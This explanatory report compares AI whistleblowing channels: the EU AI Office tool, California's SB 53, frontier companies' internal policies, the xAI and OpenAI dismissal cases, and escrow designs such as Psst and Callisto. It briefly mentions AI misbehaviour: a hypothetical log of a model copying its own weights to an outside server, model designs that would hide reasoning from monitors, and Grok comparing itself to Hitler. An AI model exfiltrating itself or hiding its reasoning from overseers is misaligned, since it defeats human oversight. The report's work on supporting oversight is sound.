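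The difference could also matter to a worker who wants to go to the press. The directive protects some public disclosures, including those made after an authority has failed to take appropriate action in time. Article 6(4) suggests that inaction by the AI Office should count, but the rule on public disclosure refers to reports made to national authorities. A worker who went public because the office had not acted might have to wait for a court to decide whether the disclosure was protected.

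People who used the tool before August 2026 had to rely mainly on confidentiality. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, argued that existing whistleblower rules on product safety might already protect some of them, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, did not amend the articles behind the three channels: Articles 85 and 89, Article 87 (which applies the Whistleblower Directive to the Act), and Article 90 (on the panel's alerts). Outsiders still have no right to complain about a model, and the AI Office's reply deadlines are still voluntary.

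The complaint tool now covers more systems, however. The AI Office has exclusive power over systems that a company builds on its own model or on one from the same corporate group, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and the courts. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, including YouTube, TikTok and Google Search. PPC Land notes that complaints about these platforms' systems now go to one place instead of 27 national ones. But the same amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, so for now people can complain about fewer kinds of breach.

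The office also gained powers to inspect premises and to order companies to keep documents. It can use these powers in response to a complaint, even before opening a formal investigation. An order to keep documents would reduce the risk that a company deletes evidence after learning of a complaint. These powers apply to AI systems, while separate provisions govern cases about models.

The amendments helped national authorities more than complainants. If a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a system, the office must reply within four months and explain any refusal to act. A member of the public with an allegation about a system could try to persuade a national authority to make the request, since the office would have to answer it.

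### What the accused company can see

The European Commission's procedure exposes a source later than that of the Federal Election Commission, which sends the accused a copy of the complaint within days. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs cases that could lead to a fine for a model provider, the provider cannot see the file until the European Commission has sent it preliminary findings. By then, investigators have had time to collect evidence.

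The company then gets the documents cited in the findings, with confidential parts removed. A small group of its outside lawyers and experts can normally read the whole unredacted file, but must not share it with the company. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document if disclosure would harm the person who supplied it more than it would help the defence.

The regulation treats people who supply documents voluntarily as having agreed to this access, and has no separate rule for whistleblowers. The AI Office has promised not to share identifying information with third parties without a whistleblower's consent, but copies of the two messages in the test report could still identify the evaluator. Describing the messages would be safer than including copies, as it would be in the American channels.

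A company that files a signed downstream complaint gains the right to be heard before the Commission closes any proceedings it opens because of that complaint. The company has no such right if the Commission never opens proceedings, and whistleblowers do not have it at all.

The Commission is drafting similar rules for cases about AI systems. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, broadly supported the draft's limits on access to the file in its November 2026 *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*. It also asked for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information.

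### Use, staffing and early enforcement

No figures on the use of the three channels have become public. AI CERTs, a training company, found none by early 2026, but it cites numbers for older European Commission channels. The channel for the Digital Markets Act, a law on large online platforms, received 20 whistleblower reports in 2024, and the antitrust channel has averaged about 100 messages a year since 2017. The US Securities and Exchange Commission receives about 100 tips every working day.

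According to AIWI, three staff members receive every report sent through the AI Office's whistleblower tool. If 100 reports arrived in a year, each person would receive fewer than one a week. The office would then have little reason to require names or oaths just to reduce its workload.

Investigating reports takes more people than reading them. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the office's enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office also has to supervise companies that nobody has complained about.

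The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them August 29. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

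Neither account links the requests to a complaint or a whistleblower. The office could have found the missing summaries by checking company websites.

Whistleblower groups have mostly welcomed the tool. AIWI, which gave the office some advice on its policies, quotes an employee of a leading AI company who wanted a channel where sharing information was clearly authorised. AIWI cautions that it cannot verify the confidentiality protections in practice and that the office has yet to prove it can enforce the Act. Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* argues that SB 53 falls short of the European standard, and that reporting channels must be anonymous and have enough staff who understand the technical issues. SB 53 does fall short on anonymity, but it gives covered employees in California a remedy against dismissal that the EU cannot give them.

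### The test report in Europe and the United States

An evaluator working in the EU could send the test report through the whistleblower tool without naming the manager responsible or handing over the messages. The evaluator would argue that releasing the model without the safeguard left a systemic risk that Article 55 required the company to reduce. This argument would still work if only an unpublished policy required the safeguard, unlike a claim under SB 53 that a company broke its published framework. It could also cover a safeguard meant to stop criminals from using the model for large-scale cyberattacks, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out.

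Breaking the framework would not by itself prove a breach in Europe. The company could say that other measures had reduced the risk enough, and the AI Office would have to assess the model.

The Commission has unusually strong powers to do that. It can demand the same access as the company's own employees, including to the model's weights. It can also make the company switch off logging of the investigators' activity if that is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. Staff could then repeat the evaluator's test without showing the company which safeguard they were checking.

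If the evaluator was right, the Commission could require the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. In an urgent case, the Commission can block a model before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The company could still offer the model without the safeguard outside the EU.

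An evaluator in San Francisco could file the same report through the same inbox, but without the directive's protection, which AIWI believes applies to people whose employment contracts fall under EU law. An evaluator in London would also have to rely on national law, since the United Kingdom has left the EU.

American law may not provide the missing protection. SB 53 protects covered employees who report to California's Attorney General or a federal authority, and the AI Office is neither. The federal immunity for revealing trade secrets covers confidential reports to federal, state and local officials, so sending the AI Office copies of the messages might expose the evaluator to a lawsuit. AIWI suggests that some Americans could gain protection through the Securities and Exchange Commission, but they would have to follow a separate procedure and have information that the company misled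 investors.

The evaluator could also report to the Attorney General, and California law would protect that report. If the company later dismissed the evaluator, it might claim that it did so because of the disclosure to Brussels, not the one to California. A lawyer could help the evaluator decide what to send to each office, and in what order.

| Who has the information | Formal route for a breach of the model rules | Can they stay anonymous? | EU protection from retaliation |
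|---|---|---|---|
| Employee or contractor in the EU | Whistleblower tool | Yes | Yes, with reasonable grounds |
| Employee in the United States | Whistleblower tool | Yes | Generally no |
| Company building on the model | Downstream channel | No | Generally no |
| Outside researcher | None | No formal route | No |

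## Reporting channels inside AI companies

An AI company can act on a warning faster than any regulator because it already has the records and can withdraw its own model, but it can also fire the person who gave the warning. Most insiders still report to their employer first. AIWI's campaign page *AI Companies* cites a 2021 report finding that three quarters of SEC whistleblower award recipients had first raised the problem internally.

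### What SB 53 requires

Under SB 53, large frontier developers must give covered employees a "reasonable" way to report anonymously inside the company. These employees can report a danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's rules for developers. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a law firm's summary, the company must also:

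- update the reporter every month on the investigation and any action taken;
- send its officers and directors a summary of reports and responses every quarter, except those whom a report accuses;
- give employees written notice of their rights every year and have them acknowledge it.

Illinois's SB 315 contains the same anonymous channel and monthly updates, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes.

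The monthly updates require the company to stay in contact with anonymous reporters, which California's own hotline does not do. The quarterly summaries take warnings past the managers who may have caused the problem and up to the directors. A director who has read that staff reported a skipped safeguard will find it hard to deny knowing about it later.

The exception for accused officers works only if the company knows whom the report accuses. The evaluator in the test report does not know who ordered the release. If an executive ordered it, that executive could receive the summary along with the other recipients, because the company would have no reason to withhold a report that accuses nobody in particular.

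LawAI criticises the law for not explaining what makes a channel "reasonable". A company could put the channel under its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or under an executive who might be the subject of a report.

SB 53 lets an employee use the channel if they believe "in good faith" that there is a danger or a violation, but protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" it. Suppose a safety engineer sees a log in which a model copies its own weights to an outside server, and reports it within minutes, missing a note at the top that the server was simulated. The engineer was entitled to use the channel because the belief was honest. But a court might find the belief unreasonable, and SB 53 would then provide no remedy if the company identified and dismissed the engineer.

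Reasonable cause is a lenient standard, so few honest reports are likely to fall into this gap. People who report quickly are most at risk. Checking further would make their belief more reasonable, but it could mean opening files they do not normally use, which the company may notice.

Anonymity is also a weak protection. LawAI expects that companies will often be able to work out who sent an anonymous report, especially if only covered employees can use the channel, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid companies from trying. Each answer the sender gives an investigator can also narrow the list of possible senders. Opening the channel to all staff would help when many people saw the problem, but it would do little to hide the evaluator if only six people received the two messages. Some proposed designs are meant to address this, such as holding a report in escrow until a second person makes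 a matching one.

### The companies' policies

OpenAI first published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. Anthropic published part of its policy in December 2025. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not published full policies but have described theirs in surveys by the Future of Life Institute. The comparison below combines the published documents with the companies' answers in the institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) and its July 2026 ratings.

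| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Full | Covers its safety framework only | Code of conduct only | Code of conduct and harassment policy | None |
| Who receives safety reports | Compliance team | Responsible Scaling Officer | Several offices, including the board | Planned: governance staff and two AI executives | Managers, legal or HR |
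| Anonymous reports | Yes, with replies | Yes, with replies | Yes | Planned for AI risks | Yes, without stated technical safeguards |
| Appeal against the outcome | None stated | None found | Partial | None found | None found |
| Contractors | Covered, with a detour for some reports | Covered | Covered, with fewer channels | Covered | No information |
| Rating out of 10 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

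No company in the table is known to require an oath or documents. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) comes closest to a filing requirement, warning that staff may be unable to investigate a report that is "too vague". Anthropic's policy has a section on what a report should contain.

OpenAI has separate procedures for misconduct and for AI safety concerns. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally provides an update within 30. If the allegation is credible, one of its investigation teams gathers documents and interviews people. When someone raises a safety concern, the compliance team and subject experts check whether the right people made the decision with enough information. Under the policy, this check is not a formal investigation and has no deadline.

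The same facts can fit OpenAI's procedure for safety concerns or its procedure for misconduct. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, as a safety concern. But it treats intentional breaches of its AI safety policies, and any breach of AI safety law, as misconduct. Because SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework, an employee could report a missing safeguard as misconduct and would have a better claim to an investigation than if they reported it as a safety concern.

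AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company. It counts the new deadlines among the main improvements, although they appear only in the misconduct procedure. AIWI also found that the policy does not mention several SB 53 requirements: the monthly updates, the quarterly summaries, the yearly notice and a separate process for reports about senior leaders. OpenAI must comply with the law anyway, but an employee who reads only the policy would not know to expect them.

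The policy also gives employees no direct route to the board. The compliance team can pass a safety concern to senior leadership, an internal safety advisory group or the board's safety committee. The team can close the review if it decides the right people have already considered the matter, and the policy offers no appeal.

Unlike SB 53, OpenAI's policy covers contractors, but it asks them to report to their own employer first if the concern does not involve OpenAI employees and is not an emergency. A contractor who finds a dangerous flaw in a model might not know whether an OpenAI employee was involved. The contractor's employer may also be reluctant to pass on bad news to a major client.

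Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that anonymous reports arrive through software from NAVEX, a company that sells hotlines, and go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan. Reports about that officer go to Anthropic's president. The officer can probably understand a technical report quickly, but also oversees the framework that the company is accused of breaking. Anthropic has committed to internal and external reviews of whether it follows the policy, and AIWI describes it as the first frontier AI company to do so publicly.

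Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a channel for reporting AI risks. All reports would ultimately reach its internal governance staff, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. Employees might hesitate to use the channel to report a release that one of those executives had approved.

In late 2025, xAI told the institute that its policy explicitly covered violations of law. xAI did not select violations of its safety framework, or credible safety concerns that break no rule, as covered. If SB 53 makes the framework binding, a breach of it would now count as a violation of law.

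### What the ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute scores each company on 29 items, including whether it protects former employees and whether it measures how well its reporting system works. The institute averages the scores within each of five categories, then averages the five results. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored within 0.3 points of each other, and a single item can account for most of that difference.

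The institute gave OpenAI zero for secure two-way communication with anonymous reporters. But according to OpenAI's policy, staff can use its Integrity Line to write to anonymous reporters without learning who they are, and the company cannot see metadata that would identify them. Changing that zero to ten would raise OpenAI's overall score from 5.4 to about 5.6, level with Google. The institute may have been too generous on another item. It gave OpenAI full marks for having a separate channel for reports about senior executives, but AIWI could not find one in the policy.

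Google's answers are harder to check because its detailed policies are private. In the 2025 survey, Google DeepMind said it acknowledged reports within seven days and gave a final outcome within 90. In the 2026 ratings, Google scored zero out of ten for the first deadline and two for a similar version of the second. Outsiders cannot tell whether the policy changed, the later evidence was incomplete or one of the accounts was wrong.

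All nine companies that the institute rated scored zero for tracking outcomes such as retaliation, appeals and reporters' satisfaction. A company gets zero if no information is available, so some may track these outcomes privately. Other industries are more open; AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

A good policy also does not guarantee that a company will treat whistleblowers well. The institute considered Meta's policy reasonable but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. AIWI adds that a company's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable in court, because standard US employment contracts let employers dismiss people at will. An employee may have to rely on a statute instead.

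The Supreme Court ruled in a case involving the company Digital Realty that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection from retaliation does not extend to people who report to their employer but not to the SEC. An employee with evidence that the company misled investors could therefore lose this protection by waiting for the internal process to finish before going to the SEC.

### Devin Kim's suit against xAI

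Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in a California court in June 2026, alleging that xAI retaliated against Kim for complaining internally about safety. Kim joined xAI in 2024 as one of its first hires, soon moved into a leadership role, and now heads the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

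According to the suit, Kim repeatedly warned that neglecting safety in the chatbot Grok "virtually guaranteed" that xAI would commit unlawful acts, from inciting discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, allegedly rejected safety measures that Elon Musk had told the company to adopt. Ba fired Kim in September 2025, shortly before Kim was due to present safety findings to company leaders.

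Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reports Kim's further allegations that Ba misrepresented a coding model's metrics to avoid an audit required by EU rules, and that he preferred releasing an unsafe model to releasing a poor one until Musk intervened. Ba left xAI in February 2026. Neither xAI nor SpaceX had commented when the press reported the suit, so these accounts give only Kim's version. xAI had earlier apologised after Grok compared itself to Hitler, and blamed outdated code and manipulation by users.

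SB 53 was not yet in force when Ba dismissed Kim, so the claim has to rest on older California law. The general whistleblower statute protects complaints made to a supervisor, so Kim did not need to contact a regulator. Showing that the complaints were about violations of law may be harder. Kim warned that xAI would break the law if it carried on as it was, and the company could argue that this was a prediction. The alleged evasion of EU rules is more specific, but the statute refers to local, state and federal law.

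If the same events happened today, SB 53 might protect a warning that Grok could help someone build a weapon, even if the company had not violated any law. But Kim would have to count as a covered employee. Kim last led work on tools for post-training, the stage that shapes how a trained model behaves, and a court might not consider that a job managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

The case also shows why it matters who receives a report. According to Kim, Ba, the supervisor who heard the complaints, was blocking safety measures that Musk wanted. If that is right, a channel that bypassed Ba could have helped both Kim and the company.

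### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers who had publicly criticised the pace of AI development. In its first statement, reported in The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, the company said they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures".

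The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Current models write out much of their reasoning before they answer, and staff read it for signs of misbehaviour. Over the summer, the OpenAI researchers had worried that new designs would hide more of this reasoning. Balesni and others drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that would prevent this monitoring. Balesni discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and shared a version with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Balesni says that OpenAI had authorised the conversation and that the shared version contained no company secrets.

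Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was investigating the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the records. Korbak and Greenblatt talked on OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On September 1, the news site The Information published details of how OpenAI's Astra model worked. OpenAI began a leak investigation, and its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Investigators identified Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and found that some of the researchers had sent him disappearing messages on Signal. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

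The two sides disagree about the reasons:

- Korbak says OpenAI gave only one reason, and only verbally: the way Korbak had communicated with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that "talking to METR was my job".
- Balesni says OpenAI complained of too much contact with outside safety groups and implied that Balesni had leaked secrets, which Balesni denies.
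- Wang says the stated reason was repeated access to an executive's email. Wang had asked OpenAI to remove that access almost a year earlier, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman said that the company had no problem with the access itself.
- OpenAI says that all three broke clear policies and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said it had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described. The spokeswoman said that Signal was not an approved channel but that its use was not the only reason.

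Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. OpenAI has not published its evidence. An employer can have good legal reasons to keep such evidence private, but without it outsiders cannot tell a serious leak from a pretext.

OpenAI's whistleblowing policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of "non-approved communication channels" as examples of misconduct. It also lists the security investigations team among the places where employees can report misconduct. According to the Journal, a team of that name questioned the three researchers about the leak. An employee considering a report to security may now wonder whether the team will investigate the problem or the person who reported it.

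On October 8, the researchers published a letter asking OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company, preserve the ability to monitor models' reasoning, and set clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, argues that the company would have expressed support for the requests whatever its real reasons. How much outside assessors can see and publish would be better evidence than that expression of support. The Journal reports that OpenAI ran a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers assessed its safety systems, and that METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings.

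The effect on other staff is harder to observe, but Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar accused the company of firing whistleblowers and promised to send it a demand for transparency.

### Whom the researchers could safely have told

California law would protect a qualifying report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone at the company with authority over the researcher. SB 53 adds reports to covered colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem. A report to an executive would therefore normally be protected, and a report to a board member probably would be too. Neither list includes journalists or the private organisations METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI's own policy protects reports to outside authorities, meaning public bodies.

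When Korbak spoke to METR, the protection came from OpenAI's permission, and the company could dispute how far that permission went. An employee who helps an outside assessor at the company's request can therefore have less legal protection than one who calls a state hotline. Anthropic set clearer limits by telling staff to share information with METR except for certain categories, such as the design of its models. This rule does not create a right to disclose anything, but employees at least know what they may not share.

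The researchers might still have a legal claim based on the warnings they gave inside OpenAI. They would need to show that they had reasonable cause to believe they were reporting a violation of law or a specific danger from a catastrophic risk. A warning about a future model design might be too general. If they met that test and showed that the warnings contributed to their dismissal, California law would require OpenAI to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway, which would probably require it to produce the evidence it has kept private.

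### Evidence from hotlines in other industries

The best-known research on hotline use is a 2020 analysis by the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch of nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. AIWI quotes their main finding, that companies with more reports had fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and paid smaller amounts. This suggests that managers who take a busy hotline as a sign of trouble may be mistaken.

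This is a reason not to treat a low number of reports as good news, which matters for AI companies whose directors will see quarterly summaries. It does not prove that reports prevent lawsuits, because a well-run company may both encourage employees to speak up and break fewer laws.

NAVEX, which sells hotline services and provides Anthropic's reporting software, supplied the data. The researchers did not work for NAVEX, but they studied only companies that had chosen to buy such a system. A survey by another vendor, EQS, covers more than 1,200 companies. Among those that had lost money through misconduct, a third said they had uncovered more than 80% of the loss through their whistleblowing channels. EQS has a commercial interest in that result, and companies can count only the losses they know about.

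In NAVEX's customer surveys, companies have also confirmed a larger share of named reports than of anonymous ones. The accused company usually decides which reports count as confirmed, so the gap may partly reflect whom investigators believed or how hard they looked. Anonymous reporters may also not return to the system to answer questions, so some of the gap could close if companies replied promptly and reporters checked for messages.

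Even if anonymous reports were less reliable than named ones, that would not justify refusing them. Suppose a company confirms 50 of 100 named reports and 30 of 100 anonymous ones. If it banned anonymity and a third of the anonymous reporters then gave their names, it would lose about 20 true reports. Those might include the most serious ones, since people who accuse powerful colleagues have more reason to hide their identity. No AI company has published figures that would allow this comparison.

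Internal reporting also seems to carry a higher risk of retaliation. AIWI states that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. Most whistleblowers start inside the company, so internal reporters would make up most of these cases even if their risk were no higher. But 95% is well above the three quarters of award recipients who first reported internally, which gives a rough idea of the extra risk, though the two figures describe different groups. Internal reporters likely face more retaliation in part because an employer cannot punish someone for a report it does not know about.

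AIWI's interviews and anonymous survey of AI insiders suggest that some would not use an internal channel, though AIWI does not claim that its sample is representative. Many did not know or understand their company's system, and one respondent felt uncomfortable even asking about it. A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken whistleblowing training. A company could easily fix this problem by training everyone.

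### The test report inside the company

At OpenAI, the evaluator could submit the test report through the Integrity Line without giving a name, providing documents or saying who ordered the release. The report should state the model, the release date and the part of the safety framework that requires the safeguard, so that nobody can dismiss it as too vague. It should also describe the omission as a possible violation of SB 53. If the evaluator called it only a safety concern, the compliance team could find that the right executives had approved the release and close the review without deciding whether the framework allowed it.

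Anthropic's published policy directly covers reports about its safety framework. But if the Responsible Scaling Officer might have approved the release, the evaluator would have to decide whether to send the report to the president instead, without knowing who was responsible. An evaluator at xAI would have less information, because the company has published no policy and did not tell the Future of Life Institute of any technical measures to protect anonymous reporters.

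For this report, the great advantage of the internal channel is speed. An investigator with access to company systems could read the two messages and the approval record on the same day, without a subpoena, and the company could restore the safeguard that evening. The evaluator would also not need to copy anything, which avoids a legal risk because OpenAI's policy treats taking documents outside its systems as theft unless the law protects it.

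The company might also have an innocent explanation. Perhaps another safeguard does the same job and the evaluator's team never heard about it. An internal investigator could explain this in a few lines through the anonymous inbox, while a state lawyer might need months to learn it.

However, the evaluator would be warning the people who control the evidence. If senior leaders deliberately decided on the release, they could rewrite the framework, look for the sender or declare the matter closed. The evaluator cannot know beforehand whether the release was a mistake or deliberate, and may not be able to tell from the two messages.

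California does not require employees to report internally first. An evaluator who trusts the compliance team could start there, keep a dated note of the report, and go to the Attorney General if a month passes without the update that SB 53 requires. An evaluator who suspects the leadership, or who thinks the model could cause serious harm within days, has good reason to contact the state first. A contractor takes a greater risk either way, because SB 53 would not protect the report and the company's own promise of protection may be unenforceable.

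## Proposed designs using outside advice, escrow and random noise

An insider who distrusts the company's own channel and doubts that a regulator will act still has to take the first step alone. Several designs would make that step less risky. Insiders could get independent advice before filing, leave a report with an intermediary that holds it until a colleague makes a matching one, or answer a survey that hides true answers among random ones. Working versions of all three exist, but there is little evidence on how well they would expose unsafe conduct at AI companies.

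### Expert advice without revealing secrets

Insiders often cannot tell whether something they have seen is dangerous or normal. AIWI runs a question service for them, and AIWI's *Third Opinion* sets out the steps:

- The insider writes a question that contains no confidential information and does not reveal the company, and submits it through Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from.
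- The service stores no email address, so the insider gets login details and has to check back for messages.
- Staff refine the question with the insider, if necessary on an anonymous call, and they choose independent experts together.
- The experts accept confidentiality terms before they see the question. Staff pass on their answers and any follow-up questions.
- AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity.

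In AIWI's example, an employee is uneasy that their company does not publish its safety test results. The employee first asks whether "my lab" should publish them. The question is then refined to cover which considerations should decide the matter, when not publishing is acceptable, and what leading companies have done. Researchers answer over about three weeks.

The evaluator in the test report could ask outside experts when it is reasonable to release a model with a high cybersecurity risk before a planned safeguard is ready, and which other measures might replace the safeguard. From their answer, the evaluator could learn whether releasing the model without the safeguard was likely to be dangerous, but not whether the company had used one of the other measures, because the experts would know nothing about the company.

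A more specific question would get a more useful answer but would be easier to trace. AIWI tells insiders to consider whether a knowledgeable colleague reading the question could work out its source. If only one company had recently released a model in that risk category, even the evaluator's careful question might identify the company.

An expert's agreement could also serve as legal evidence that the evaluator had a reasonable belief behind a later report, but the evaluator would need to save a copy before AIWI deleted the conversation. If the expert instead called the omission harmless, and the evaluator reported it anyway and was later dismissed, the company could use the expert's answer to argue that the belief was unreasonable.

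AIWI does not guarantee that it will find an expert or that the expert will be right. Its staff are not the insider's lawyers, so lawyer-client privilege probably does not cover the conversation. A court could order AIWI to hand over anything it had not yet deleted, so the ban on sharing secrets protects the insider as well as the company.

AIWI's description of the service does not say how many questions it has handled. Ganz and Koch still listed the service in July 2026.

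Governments could pay for this kind of advice. According to AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report*, some European countries already provide independent advisers who help potential whistleblowers understand whether the rules cover their concerns. Advice could screen out weak reports more gently than an oath or a fee, since people who learn their worry is unfounded can drop it privately. The only extra burden on people with strong evidence would be the delay.

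### Psst's deposit service

Psst, a nonprofit co-founded by the whistleblower lawyer Jennifer Gibson, takes concerns that insiders cannot yet prove. Psst tells them they do not need to have the whole story or even know whether the conduct is illegal. They visit its website from a personal device, away from their employer's network. There they name the company and area of work and describe the concern. The browser encrypts the description before sending it.

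In August 2026, the deposit page of Psst offered these choices:

- speak to a lawyer immediately;
- keep the deposit encrypted unless another one matches it, then speak to a lawyer;
- store a private, date-stamped record without sharing it with anyone.

Anyone who wants to hear from a lawyer must leave contact details, which can be an email address created for the purpose. If two deposits match, the lawyers contact each person separately without revealing who the other is. The two can later decide to act together. AIWI's *Psst*, a profile of the organisation, adds that Psst takes cases in which nobody has broken the law, but not classified information or large dumps of documents.

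Psst received roughly 100 requests for support in its first year, including 55 deposits in a trial version of its safe, according to GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*. Gibson said that most people wanted to speak to a lawyer right away and that the system had found at least one match. Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp who sued Meta for allegedly ignoring security flaws, used the service. The number of requests suggests a demand for free legal advice but is too small to show whether matching works.

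Psst's main protection is legal privilege, and depositors who ask for contact confirm that they are seeking legal advice. Privilege may be harder to claim for a private record that no lawyer has been asked to read. TIME notes that a Psst lawyer has the decryption key and that an adversary could sue to obtain it. Psst promises to fight any attempt to do so. It also leaves the company name and area of work unencrypted so that its lawyers can look for matches. A thief who copied the database might therefore learn that someone at a particular company had a concern about safety.

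A deposit is also not a report to the government, so SB 53 would probably not treat the deposit itself as a protected disclosure if the employer found out about it. The federal immunity for revealing trade secrets covers only suspected lawbreaking. An evaluator who tells a lawyer that the company broke its framework in California therefore has a much better claim to immunity than one worried about a danger that breaks no law.

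### How an information escrow works

Psst's matching option is a form of information escrow, in which an intermediary holds a report and releases it only if certain conditions are met. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposed one for complaints of sexual harassment at universities. The intermediary would hold a complaint until a second person accused the same professor, then send both complaints to the authorities.

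Depositors would not know whether they were the first, but they would know they would not be the only accuser. Investigators would also have less reason to suspect copying, since the second person would not have known about the first complaint.

Callisto, a nonprofit for survivors of sexual assault at US colleges, put a similar idea into practice. Callisto's *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault* describes its original system, which sent both reports to the college once a second student named the same perpetrator. The current system lets survivors decide whether to report. When two or more people enter the same identifier for a perpetrator, a legal counsellor verifies the match, then contacts the survivors individually.

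Suppose five colleagues at an AI company see the same hazard. If each has an 8% chance of reporting it alone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.92⁵, or 34%. If each has a 30% chance of using an escrow, because it feels safer, the chance of at least two deposits is 1 − 0.7⁵ − (5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴), or 47%.

| People who saw the hazard | Chance of at least one direct report | Chance of at least two deposits |
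|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0% |
| 2 | 15% | 9% |
| 3 | 22% | 22% |
| 5 | 34% | 47% |
| 10 | 57% | 85% |

The escrow does better than individual reporting only if it makes people much more willing to come forward. With five witnesses, each would need at least a 24% chance of depositing a report, three times the chance of reporting alone. If the escrow required three deposits instead of two, its chance of releasing a report would fall from 47% to 16%. The calculation assumes that witnesses decide independently, but people who work together may not.

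### What simulations and Callisto's records show

Ayres and Unkovic ran a simulation in which one harassment victim in ten would complain without an escrow. Once an escrow was available, 5% of those victims used it instead of complaining directly, and 15% of those who would otherwise have stayed silent also used it. The share of harassing professors who faced an investigation rose from 27.3% to 31.2%. Nearly 75% of the complaints placed in escrow were never matched, and this rose to 97.1% when release required three complaints.

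In the simulation, the escrow's benefit disappeared if about 30% of the people willing to complain directly used the escrow instead. An escrow can therefore reduce investigations by offering a more comfortable alternative to people who would otherwise complain directly. Ayres and Unkovic based their inputs on informal conversations with professors and students, so the simulation is a better guide to when an escrow might help than to how much.

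Callisto's match rate appears to be much lower than the simulation's. *Callisto*, a blog post by the law firm DLaw Group, reports that about one in 40 people who entered the matching system found a match. Other victims of the same person may never have heard of Callisto, or may not want to use it. Telling everyone at one AI company about an escrow would be easier, but they would still have to trust it.

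Callisto's *Our Impact* reports that people in 49 states have created accounts since Callisto opened to every US college in fall 2023, and that some matches involved three or more survivors. Callisto also states that users of its original system were six times more likely to report an assault. That comparison may exaggerate the system's effect, because people who look for a reporting tool are probably already more willing to report.

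One student used Callisto nearly two years after an assault and had a match within months. Several students harmed by the same person then brought a complaint to their college, which each had wanted to do but felt unable to do alone. Callisto published the student's undated account a week after announcing that it would probably have to close for lack of money. An escrow may need to keep reports for years, so it should decide in advance who will take them over or destroy them if it closes.

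### When an escrow fails

An escrow alone cannot help a single witness, so Ayres and Unkovic would let depositors turn a deposit into a direct complaint at any time. Depositors normally could not withdraw a deposit for a year or two, because otherwise people could make one just to find out whether someone else had complained. Ayres and Unkovic acknowledge that this rule might deter an insider who is unsure about reporting.

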